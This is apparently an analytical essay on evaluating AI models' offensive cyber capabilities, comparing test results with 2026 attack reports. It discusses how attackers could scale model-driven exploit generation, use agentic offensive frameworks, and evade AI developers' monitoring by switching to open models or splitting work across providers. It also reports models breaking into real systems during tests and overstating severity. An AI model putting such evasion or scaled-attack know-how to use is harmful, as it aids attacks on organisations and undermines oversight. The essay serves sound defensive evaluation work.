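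In Mozilla's experience, upgrading the model while keeping the rest of the system the same makes the system better at spotting possible bugs, building test cases that prove them, and explaining their causes and effects. Better test cases and explanations reduce the work for the people who read the bug reports.

### False alarms and severity

Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovering vulnerabilities comes mostly from fewer false positives and better ranking of the flaws it finds. Skill at exploitation helps with both, because a model that can build a working attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Cloudflare told Anthropic that the model's false positive rate was better than that of human testers.

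Fewer false alarms can greatly increase the number of confirmed flaws when checking is the bottleneck. Suppose a security team has 100 hours and needs two hours to check each report. If 30% of reports are wrong, the team confirms 35 real flaws. If only 6% are wrong, it confirms 47, about a third more, even if the model produces no extra reports.

The published error rates aren't directly comparable. Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives across its products with several models, and the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching. Anthropic's dashboard shows that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the open-source findings they reviewed, which implies a false-positive rate of only 5.8%. That figure covers several Claude models and only 17% of the candidates, which weren't a random sample because Anthropic prioritises the findings its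 models rate as serious. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a confirmed finding isn't necessarily useful.

Cisco, another Glasswing partner, wrote that a leading model's unchecked claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless", according to Axios. Cisco got better results when it told the models to make checkable claims and then check them. A company that does this may see far fewer false alarms than one that uses the same model without these checks.

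The evidence on severity is mixed. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's skill at combining minor flaws helped Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks decide which ones to fix. But XBOW found that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

Claude models in general also rated flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers findings rated by both, of which Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The 91.5% figure overstates how often Claude calls a flaw serious, because people checked the ones it rated serious first. In May, Mythos Preview had rated just 27% of its open-source candidates as high or critical. When reviewers assessed 1,752 of its high and critical findings, they agreed with the rating for only 62.4%. Neither comparison includes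 an older model, so Mythos Preview may rank flaws better than its predecessors even if it exaggerates their severity.

### The people who check and patch

People check findings much more slowly than models produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the early pace. Anthropic then sped up, but the number of unreported candidates still grew from about 21,400 in May to 32,900 in November. Some of these will turn out to be false alarms or repeats.

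Much of the faster reporting came from skipping a check by an outside firm. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without this check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Skipping the check raises the number of reports but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Several had already told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

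Delay also gives other people time to find and fix the same flaws first. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and AISLE had found and supplied a fix for an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. Such cases reduce the share of findings that are new and show that those flaws could be found without the restricted model.

Firefox had enough staff to keep up with the reports. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. A project with as many flaws but only two volunteers would have fixed far fewer of them, whatever model it used.

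### From defenders to attackers

All these counts come from defenders' work, so any estimate of what attackers would gain is an inference. The shortage of reviewers and maintainers would limit attackers much less than defenders, who want to find every flaw and have to report, patch and release a fix for each one. Attackers may need only a few flaws and don't have to get them fixed. They may also need less practice with the models. Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer told Axios that attackers already have the expertise in exploiting software that many defenders are still learning to apply.

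Other differences favour defenders. They have their own source code, test systems and engineers who know the product, whereas an outsider attacking a company's private software may have none of these. The credits, too, were for defenders. A criminal with a small budget couldn't repeat a search that took thousands of runs, but might not need to if a single flaw were enough.

A count of serious flaws also overstates the number of ways an attacker can break in. Mozilla rated 180 of its 271 announced bugs as high severity, but it bases that rating on the type of crash and usually doesn't build an exploit. Many of the bugs it described can be exploited only after an attacker has taken over the part of the browser that displays web pages. A real attack would generally need several such flaws in sequence. Once defenders fix a flaw and users install the patch, attackers can no longer use it.

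The surge suggests that attackers with a similar model could find many usable flaws in software that nobody had searched with such a model. It doesn't show how many attacks would follow, or how much more an attacker could do with Mythos Preview than with the public models that came before it.

### A fair comparison

To settle the question about discovery, researchers would have to give an older and a newer model the same budget and the same checking. Both models should start from identical copies of the code, so that neither benefits from going first, and each should have a scaffold that suits it.

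The budget should be measured in money and include the cost of checking the findings. Testing at several budget levels would be better than testing at one. If the older model caught up with three times the budget, the newer model's advantage would be a threefold saving, which matters less to a state than to a petty criminal. If the older model levelled off as the budget grew while the newer one kept finding serious flaws, the newer model would have an ability that more spending on the older one couldn't easily replace.

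Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote a report. They would merge duplicate reports, reject flaws that were already public, and rate the severity of the rest by a single standard. The main result would be the number of new, confirmed, serious flaws per dollar and per hour of checking, averaged over repeated searches of several programs.

Researchers can roughly estimate the total number of flaws in a program without a complete list, by checking how many flaws both models found. Suppose the older model finds 40 real flaws, the newer one finds 60, and 20 are on both lists. The newer model has found half of the flaws that the older one found. If it also found half of all the flaws in the program, there are about 120. The true number is probably higher, because both models tend to find the easy ones.

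Mozilla is well placed to run such a test. It says swapping models in its system is trivial, and it could use a copy of Firefox from before the surge. But it shouldn't simply count how many of the 271 announced bugs each model finds. Mythos Preview found all of those, so the count would favour it and give an older model no credit for flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

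## How should cost and repeated attempts count?

A model that fails 98 times in 100 can still be dangerous if each attempt costs a few dollars and a failure does the attacker no harm. Retries help a lot with work that attackers can do on their own computers and check automatically, such as building an exploit. They help much less inside a network where defenders are watching, so the success rate per attempt is a better guide to the risk there.

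### From success rate to price

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. A success rate of 1.7% sounds negligible, but the chances add up quickly.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost at $3.81 each |
|---|---|---|
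| 1 | 1.7% | $4 |
| 10 | 16% | $38 |
| 41 | 50% | $156 |
| 100 | 82% | $381 |
| 175 | 95% | $667 |

The 1.7% success rate and $3.81 average cost per attempt are a leading model's results on a challenge about misused cryptography, reported in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*. Irregular proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Here that is $3.81 / 0.017, or $224. In a second challenge, the model had to move through a network and exploit a recently published flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many attackers could afford that price.

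The expected cost is only an average, and an attacker who budgeted exactly $224 would fail more than a third of the time. The estimate is also very uncertain when successes are rare. For example, a rate of 4.16% would fit one success in 24 runs. If that was the count, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000.

When no run solves a challenge, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping. As a rule of thumb, if a large number of runs, n, produce no success, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost of one success is probably more than a third of the total spent. A failure after $10,000 of attempts suggests a cost above roughly $3,300, but a failure after $2 is almost no evidence of difficulty.

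### Longer attempts

An attacker can also spend more on each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8% of its tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per run. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. If AISI had tested only at the lower limit, those tasks would have looked impossible for the models.

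Longer runs aren't always the cheapest way to get a success, though. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each failed run uses its whole budget, the short runs need about 40 million tokens per success and the long ones up to 167 million. The long runs would succeed six times as often but could cost about four times as much per success.

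AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult tasks, the cost per success falls and then rises as the token limit increases. Beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs. If every successful run finished within $15, an attacker could stop the others at $15 and pay at most $361 per success instead of $965.

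### Attempts that fail together

The pass@k formula can badly overstate the value of retries if p is an average over different targets. Suppose a model attacks 50 targets, breaks into one of them 85% of the time and never breaks into the other 49. Its average success rate is 1.7%, as before. But a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target will produce at least one success only about 2% of the time, because the model can break into only one of the 50.

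The expected cost of $224 would still be right for a criminal who tried each of many such targets once and didn't care which attempts succeeded, but it would be almost meaningless for a spy who needed a particular target.

Attempts on the same target can also fail for the same reason. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes got stuck in testing, trying slight variants of one strategy. Starting again may get the model unstuck, but a new copy of the same model is prone to the same oversights.

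*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten fresh runs that each had a tenth of the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the ten short runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, they raised it only from 67% to 70%. The benefit was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, and on a small set of hard mathematics problems, three recent models did better with one long run.

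The comparison didn't include hacking tasks, but software engineering is probably the closest match, since both involve long sequences of actions in which each step depends on the last. Evaluators who want to know what a hundred attempts would achieve should therefore run many attempts on each target rather than extrapolate from an average across targets.

### The cost of checking

A correct attempt is useless to an attacker who can't tell it from the wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, distinguishes coverage from precision. Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and precision is the ability to pick out the correct attempt. More attempts raise coverage, but they also produce more wrong answers to sort through.

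The security researcher Sean Heelan ran into this problem when he used OpenAI's o3 model to look for a flaw he had already found in Linux's file-sharing code. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), he reports that 8 of 100 runs found the flaw, 66 found nothing and 28 reported flaws that weren't there. (The counts total 102, so at least one must be slightly off.) When he gave the model about four times as much code, only one run found the known flaw, though another found a new one. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

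With checking included, the expected cost per success becomes

(cost of a run + share of runs that need checking × cost of a check) / success rate

Suppose a run costs $1 and an expert charges $100 to check a report. In Heelan's first test, each correct report would then cost $12.50 in runs and $450 in checking. Halving the price of the model would save only $6.25 per correct report, while an automatic check would remove nearly all of the cost. o3 is an old model and newer ones produce fewer false alarms, but the same calculation applies to any output a person has to read.

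Automatic checks work well for some flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 Firefox bugs using AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, and all of them were real. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg with Mythos Preview cost about $10,000 and produced no false positives. But a memory-error detector can't determine how serious a flaw is, and it won't detect that a website shows customers each other's invoices.

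An automatic check that sometimes passes wrong answers limits what retries can achieve. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being right and probability q of being wrong but passing the check. If the attacker keeps trying until something passes, the result is right with probability p / (p + q), however many attempts that takes. If p and q are both 1.7%, half of the answers that pass are wrong, and a bigger budget doesn't change that. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument about programming tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. When they also counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

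### New abilities and greater output

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways a model can help attackers. Capability uplift lets people carry out attacks they previously couldn't, while throughput uplift lets them carry out more attacks or carry them out faster. A novice who gets a first working exploit has gained capability, and an expert who goes from one exploit a month to one a day has gained throughput.

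A fall in price can increase both the number of attacks an attacker can launch and the number of attackers. Irregular gives the hypothetical example of an attack whose cost drops from $100,000 to $1,000. A state that could already afford the attack can now launch a hundred for the same money, while a small gang can afford its first.

Throughput also affects which victims are worth attacking. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that many poorly defended organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and go after the most valuable targets. A break-in that yields $500 doesn't justify ten hours of an expert's time, but it may well justify $50 of model use. An evaluator who asked only whether a model enabled new kinds of attack would miss this risk.

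To find where a model would make the most difference, Rodriguez and colleagues look for the costly stages of an attack:

1. Collect a representative set of attacks, much as statisticians price a basket of goods to measure inflation. The researchers chose seven typical patterns, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Identify the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise, or that are hardest to repeat on many targets.
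3. Test the model on those stages.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of how much cheaper the attacks become.

The method matters because speeding up one stage soon does little to shorten the whole attack if the other stages take as long as before. Suppose an attack takes a person 100 hours, 60 of them spent on the exploit. A model that does the exploit in 6 hours cuts the total to 46, and one that did it instantly would cut the total only to 40. Once the exploit takes only 6 hours, a better score on an exploit benchmark hardly matters, and evaluators should test the work that fills the other 40 hours.

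The paper's results are less useful than its method. They are mainly success rates, which don't show how much time or money an attacker would save, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is long out of date. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution but only 6.25% of those on exploiting flaws. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 52% on evasion. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the hardest stage for a model has shifted from exploiting flaws to avoiding detection.

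### Can spending replace skilled hackers?

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), Heelan argues that a state or criminal group may soon be limited by how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs. He presents this as a scenario worth preparing for, not a certainty.

His evidence was an experiment with a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. He had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for it in six scenarios with different defences and goals. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most took less than an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the hardest scenario, the successful GPT-5.2 run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the parallel runs.

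Heelan argues that money can replace people in this way only if the model can search for a solution without human help, is capable enough to make more progress with more tokens, and has a fast, accurate and automatic way to check the result. The scenario is more likely if the model can search offline, where no mistake permanently ends the attempt.

Whether the first condition holds depends on the target. QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan wondered how the models would perform on those larger engines. On ExploitBench's Chrome flaws, GPT-5.5 stopped making progress before it ran out of turns, where Mythos Preview often succeeded, so access to the right model mattered more than the size of the budget. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in the autumn suggests that the condition now holds for Chrome too, at least for known flaws.

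Exploit development easily meets the other conditions. An exploit should let the attacker do something the program forbids, so a script can test whether it happened. In one scenario, Heelan's script waited for a network connection that QuickJS has no normal way to make. An attacker can also fail a thousand times on a private copy of the software, then use the finished exploit once on the real target.

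Skilled people still matter in setting this up. Heelan is an experienced researcher who built the test environment and the automatic checks himself. A group without such a person would pay more per success, or might get nowhere. But once someone has built the system, running it a hundred times takes little more labour than running it once. Heelan's argument therefore better supports the claim that a group needs fewer experts than the claim that it needs none.

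### When a failure raises the alarm

The later stages of an attack don't meet Heelan's offline condition. Once inside a company's network, an intruder has to explore it, move between machines and copy data out, all on the live system. One careless step can alert the defenders, who may shut the intruder out and close the route permanently.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, fails and ends the attack with probability d, and otherwise can be repeated. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is p / (p + d), the same formula as for the faulty check.

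| Chance that an attempt ends the attack | Model that succeeds 1.7% of the time | Model that succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 15% | 80% |
| 50% | 3% | 44% |

The two models differ only in time and cost when there is no risk of detection, but with a 10% risk the weaker model usually fails even with unlimited money. A high success rate in the first few attempts therefore matters most for attacks on well-guarded targets. Irregular makes the same point about states, whose failed operations can also have legal and political consequences.

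An attacker with no particular target can move on after each failure. If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, a thousand single attempts on different targets would produce about 17 break-ins, even if every failure set off an alarm. At $3.81 an attempt, the average cost is still $224 per break-in. Defenders can raise that cost by warning each other, so that an alarm at one company protects the rest.

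Public tests provide little evidence about d. AISI's range The Last Ones had no penalty for setting off alarms, so its success rates can't show how often a model would get a second chance. Irregular's evasion tests come closer to measuring it, and progress has been slowest on them, with GPT-6 Astra at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. But those figures are averages over separate challenges, not the chance of staying hidden throughout an attack. Better models also need fewer retries. GPT-6 Astra and its successor solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every run that finished.

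### Why the cheaper model can win

Comparing models at equal token budgets favours a strong, expensive model over a slightly weaker one that costs much less. *How good is Mythos?* raised this objection to comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Suppose their true success rates on The Last Ones were 30% and 20%, in line with AISI's early results. With GPT-5.5 at a quarter of the price per token, an attacker could make four attempts with it for the cost of one with Mythos Preview, and at least one of the four would succeed 59% of the time.

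Including the cost of checking can reverse the ranking again. In this invented example, both models use the same number of tokens per run, and a person must check every report, at $200 each.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | $50 | $10 |
| Runs with a correct report | 20% | 15% |
| Runs with a wrong report | 5% | 45% |
| Cost per success, model only | $250 | $67 |
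| Cost per success, with checking | $500 | $867 |

The expensive model does better when both models use the same number of tokens. The cheap model does better when spending on the models is equal, so a criminal who could check results automatically would prefer it. A criminal who had to hire an expert to check them would prefer the expensive model, because it does better once the cost of checking is included.

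Low prices can't make up for every gap in ability. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same number of attempts in Anthropic's Firefox test, each Opus 4.6 attempt would need to cost about 1/90 as much to match Mythos Preview's cost per exploit. If a model never succeeds at a task, its cost per success is undefined, however little each attempt costs.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets, because newer models often need large budgets to reach their best results. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, since a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

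## Do real attacks match what the tests predict?

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability to foresee attacks, so their tests can be checked against recorded attacks. In 2026 the two matched only loosely. The alarm over Mythos Preview began in April, while UK officials date a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. They describe attackers using cheap models and public software against old weaknesses. Harm may therefore depend more on how cheap and widely available moderately capable models are than on the best model's score, though the attack records are too incomplete to prove this.

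### From warnings to attacks

In April, SC Media UK reported that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), would warn that models like Mythos could find and exploit flaws on a huge scale. The Record reported that the NCSC also told organisations that spring to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered hidden flaws. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the NCSC's parent agency, said AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

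Software makers were issuing patches at record rates by 22 September, when Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

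These statements don't necessarily conflict. Attackers can switch to AI without attacking more often, and AI-assisted attacks could rise markedly from a handful of cases while the total stays almost unchanged.

US agencies gave similar warnings. At the end of November, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October, but did not name the agencies hit or the culprits. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) adds that the FBI gave no incident count, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

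In August, US agencies described an "active threat" to Siemens industrial controllers, which run equipment such as pumps. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the hackers were using AI-generated scripts and known vulnerabilities, and were still scouting targets and developing their tools.

### How large was the rise?

The most detailed figures come from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts companies' reports of unauthorised access to personal data by the month the regulator received them.

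| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate rose slowly from June and then fivefold in October. For comparison, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 3.4 a day.

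The number of separate attacks may have risen much less. When a company hands personal data to a contractor, both may report the same incident, so a break-in at a contractor with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. Such duplicates could inflate the totals a lot, because Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a surge in that kind of breach. The totals are also preliminary and leave out sectors such as finance and telecoms, which report to other ministries.

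Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Breaches affecting over a million people are hard to overlook, and companies reported 22 of them in 16 days, compared with five in all of September. A few hacked contractors could still account for many of the 22.

The regulator's figures don't show whether attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but "many" could mean a quarter of them or nearly all. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives another count, with only 193 incidents in October, up 138% on September. Both counts rose steeply, but the regulator's rose by a factor of five and Haberler's by a factor of 2.4.

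Attacks can also surge without a new model. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That increase came before Mythos Preview and its rivals. The rate then held fairly steady until spring 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

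At four a week, a 13-week summer would average 52 such incidents. If they occur independently, chance could easily move the total by 14 in either direction (about twice the square root of 52). A real increase of 25% could therefore pass unnoticed, so "no comparable rise" in September doesn't rule out a modest one.

### What the attackers used

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), the NCSC's account of the rise, links the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks". These are scaffolds for AI models that were built for authorised security testing and automate an attack from the first scan to the theft of data. Martin reports that attackers either combine them with "cheap, capable open models", which anyone can download, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

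The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly all those it saw. The frameworks' advantages were speed, thoroughness, low cost and quick learning from failure. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA similarly said the frameworks hadn't changed attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, but had let attackers try more routes into more organisations. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this is mostly throughput uplift.

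High throughput can make a mediocre model more damaging than an excellent one. If ten groups each attack 20 organisations with an excellent model that succeeds 60% of the time, they break into 120. If a thousand groups each attack 100 organisations with a mediocre model that succeeds 5% of the time, they break into 5,000. The 120 may be better guarded and more important, so the gap in total harm could be smaller than the gap in break-ins.

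*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Florian Roth, a security researcher who, like Chauvin, thinks less valuable targets are losing the protection that a shortage of skilled attackers gave them. Agents make it practical to search any organisation's forgotten web addresses, old code and archived pages, so being obscure no longer helps much.

The dominant framework this autumn was ARTEX. It appeared in July, and attackers were abusing it by August. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but that did little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible online between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. The makers of a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, withdrew it after hackers used it,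 but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

Anthropic's analysis of misuse found that the most dangerous users stood out for orchestration, meaning how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer for technical skill. A public framework supplies much of that orchestration ready-made, which helps explain why such tools matter.

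Evaluators trying to forecast the autumn's attacks would have learned more from running cheap open models in public frameworks against ordinary, badly maintained systems than from testing the best model on a hardened browser again. Frontier scores are still useful, because open models improve too and the best model's score today may show what a cheap one will do later. Resellers may also be selling access to leading models. The NCSC still takes the frontier seriously, and responded to AISI's Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

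### Which predictions held up?

In an earlier forecast, the NCSC said that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed fixes. The autumn attacks fit that well. The NCSC also said that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps find flaws and build exploits. Mythos Preview stood out for this skill, but so far it is harder to see in the attack reports.

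Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has seen an AI framework turn vulnerabilities into working attacks without human help.

Tests of evasion seem to predict real attacks better. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was much worse at evading detection than at exploiting flaws, and the NCSC says the autumn attacks were easy to detect. This is only a rough match, because the attackers were mostly using other models. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

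Detection also helps less than a test might suggest, because an alert lowers the attacker's chance of success only if someone acts on it in time. Zorz notes that an attacker may go from a first foothold to stealing data in minutes. An alert can reach defenders in seconds, but Roth points out that deciding to take a live system offline can take an hour.

Automating that decision is risky. David Chismon, one of the NCSC authors, argues that attackers get a clear signal when an exploit works, while defenders often can't tell whether an action has helped. A mistaken defensive action can also shut down the system it was meant to protect. The FBI nevertheless wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

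### Why was the summer quiet?

At least five explanations could account for the gap between the spring's test results and the autumn's attacks. They predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers needed time to adopt the tools | Attacks rise months after models become good enough | ARTEX appeared in July, and the NCSC dates the rise to September |
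| Attackers couldn't get the best models | The strongest skills stay rare until similar models spread | Attackers used open models and resold access |
| Safeguards stopped them | Attackers move to models without safeguards | Many used open models, but these are also cheap |
| Easier methods still worked | Attackers with AI keep using known weaknesses | The NCSC saw no new weaknesses |
| Investigators missed the attacks | Later reports date the attacks further back | In November, the FBI dated abuse of ARTEX to at least August |

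A delay best explains the timing. According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), only the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents in September. By the end of October, Google was describing highly automated break-ins. The tools were probably slow to spread rather than slow to be invented, since criminals had already used CyberStrikeAI and another framework, HexStrike-AI, in real attacks by June.

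Restricted access can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 scored about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, and versions of it were publicly available from the spring. If access had been the only obstacle, attacks should have risen soon afterwards. OpenAI's guardrails may have helped prevent such a rise.

The move to open models doesn't settle that question, because a criminal may choose one to avoid safeguards or just to save money. A better test would be whether attackers avoided a commercial model that was cheaper and stronger than the open ones but kept its safeguards. If they did, the safeguards would probably be the reason.

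Attackers didn't need Mythos-level exploits because easy methods still worked. Someone who can log in with a leaked password has no reason to pay for an exploit. If this explanation is right, attackers would use new flaws more often as organisations fixed basic weaknesses, even if models stopped improving.

Poor detection probably hid some attacks, as the later dating of ARTEX abuse suggests. If poor detection were the main explanation, investigators should eventually find many AI-assisted attacks from the spring and early summer. The NCSC's November report still dates the start of the rise to September.

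For now, I think delay and easy methods together fit the record better than any single explanation, but I would be wrong if those investigations turned up a large wave of earlier attacks.

### Individual incidents

In November 2025, five months before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used AI agents to carry out much of an espionage campaign. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* says the AI mapped the targets' exposed systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through networks and analysed intelligence. The case shows that AI could contribute to most stages of a real attack well before the alarm in spring 2026.

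Palo Alto Networks' account of the attack is much weaker evidence of how well the AI worked alone. It says both that the AI followed a script and that it orchestrated the attack autonomously, so it is unclear how much the humans did. The account gives no success rate, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face. This shows that a model can break into a real company, but not that criminals were using models to do so. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, which suggests that even strong models often use simple methods when they are available.

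### What attack records leave out

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an analysis from June, describes some of the clues, including activity too fast for a human and malware that contacts a language model during the attack. A program called LAMEHUG does this to generate new code. Attackers can fake or hide such clues, and many victims never investigate closely enough to find them.

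These clues are more likely to reveal noisy frameworks than careful use of AI. An attacker who develops an exploit on a private computer and uses it once may leave no sign that a model wrote it. Misuse of Mythos Preview might be especially hard to see, because exploit development was the skill on which it was furthest ahead. The finding that attackers mostly used old weaknesses could partly reflect which attacks investigators can recognise as AI-assisted.

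*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If that share rose to 30% after a series of public warnings, the number of reports would double with no change in crime. Warnings about AI may also prompt investigators to look for AI use in attacks they would previously have recorded without mentioning it.

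AI companies have the clearest view of how attackers use AI, because they can check their logs for what users asked a model to do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya (2026), about 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware, and about 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through networks they had broken into. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than those it missed.

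The logs will become less useful if attackers leave hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. According to the June analysis, attackers would leave if open models became similarly cost-effective, if safeguards became too restrictive, or if most attacks didn't need the best models. The NCSC's description of the autumn attacks suggests that they have started to leave. AI companies could then detect less misuse and issue fewer bans while attacks increased. A company that looked only at its own logs might conclude that its safeguards were working.

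Attackers can also divide a job between several companies' models, so no one company sees the whole attack. Criminals' online forums show which tools are for sale, but they give an incomplete picture too, because sophisticated groups rarely discuss their methods there. One study of forum conversations from early 2025 found that criminals were generally sceptical about AI, but that is probably no longer true.

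The June analysis recommends building decoy systems that attract AI agents and record what they do. If researchers kept the same decoys running for years, they could count attacks per decoy without relying on victims' reports. But decoys would mostly record indiscriminate attacks and would probably miss a spy who had chosen a particular target.

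## Does the same evidence work for biological risk?

The same evidence works only in part for biological risk. Evaluators have plenty of benchmark scores for biology, but few public cases and nothing like a count of patched flaws. They also have trials that compare people working with a model and people working without one, which are rare in hacking. The largest trial in a real laboratory found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a useful one, and it tested models from mid-2025.

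### What changes when the harm is biological

A program can check an exploit in seconds. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A failed experiment may mean the idea was wrong, or just that someone made a mistake in the lab.

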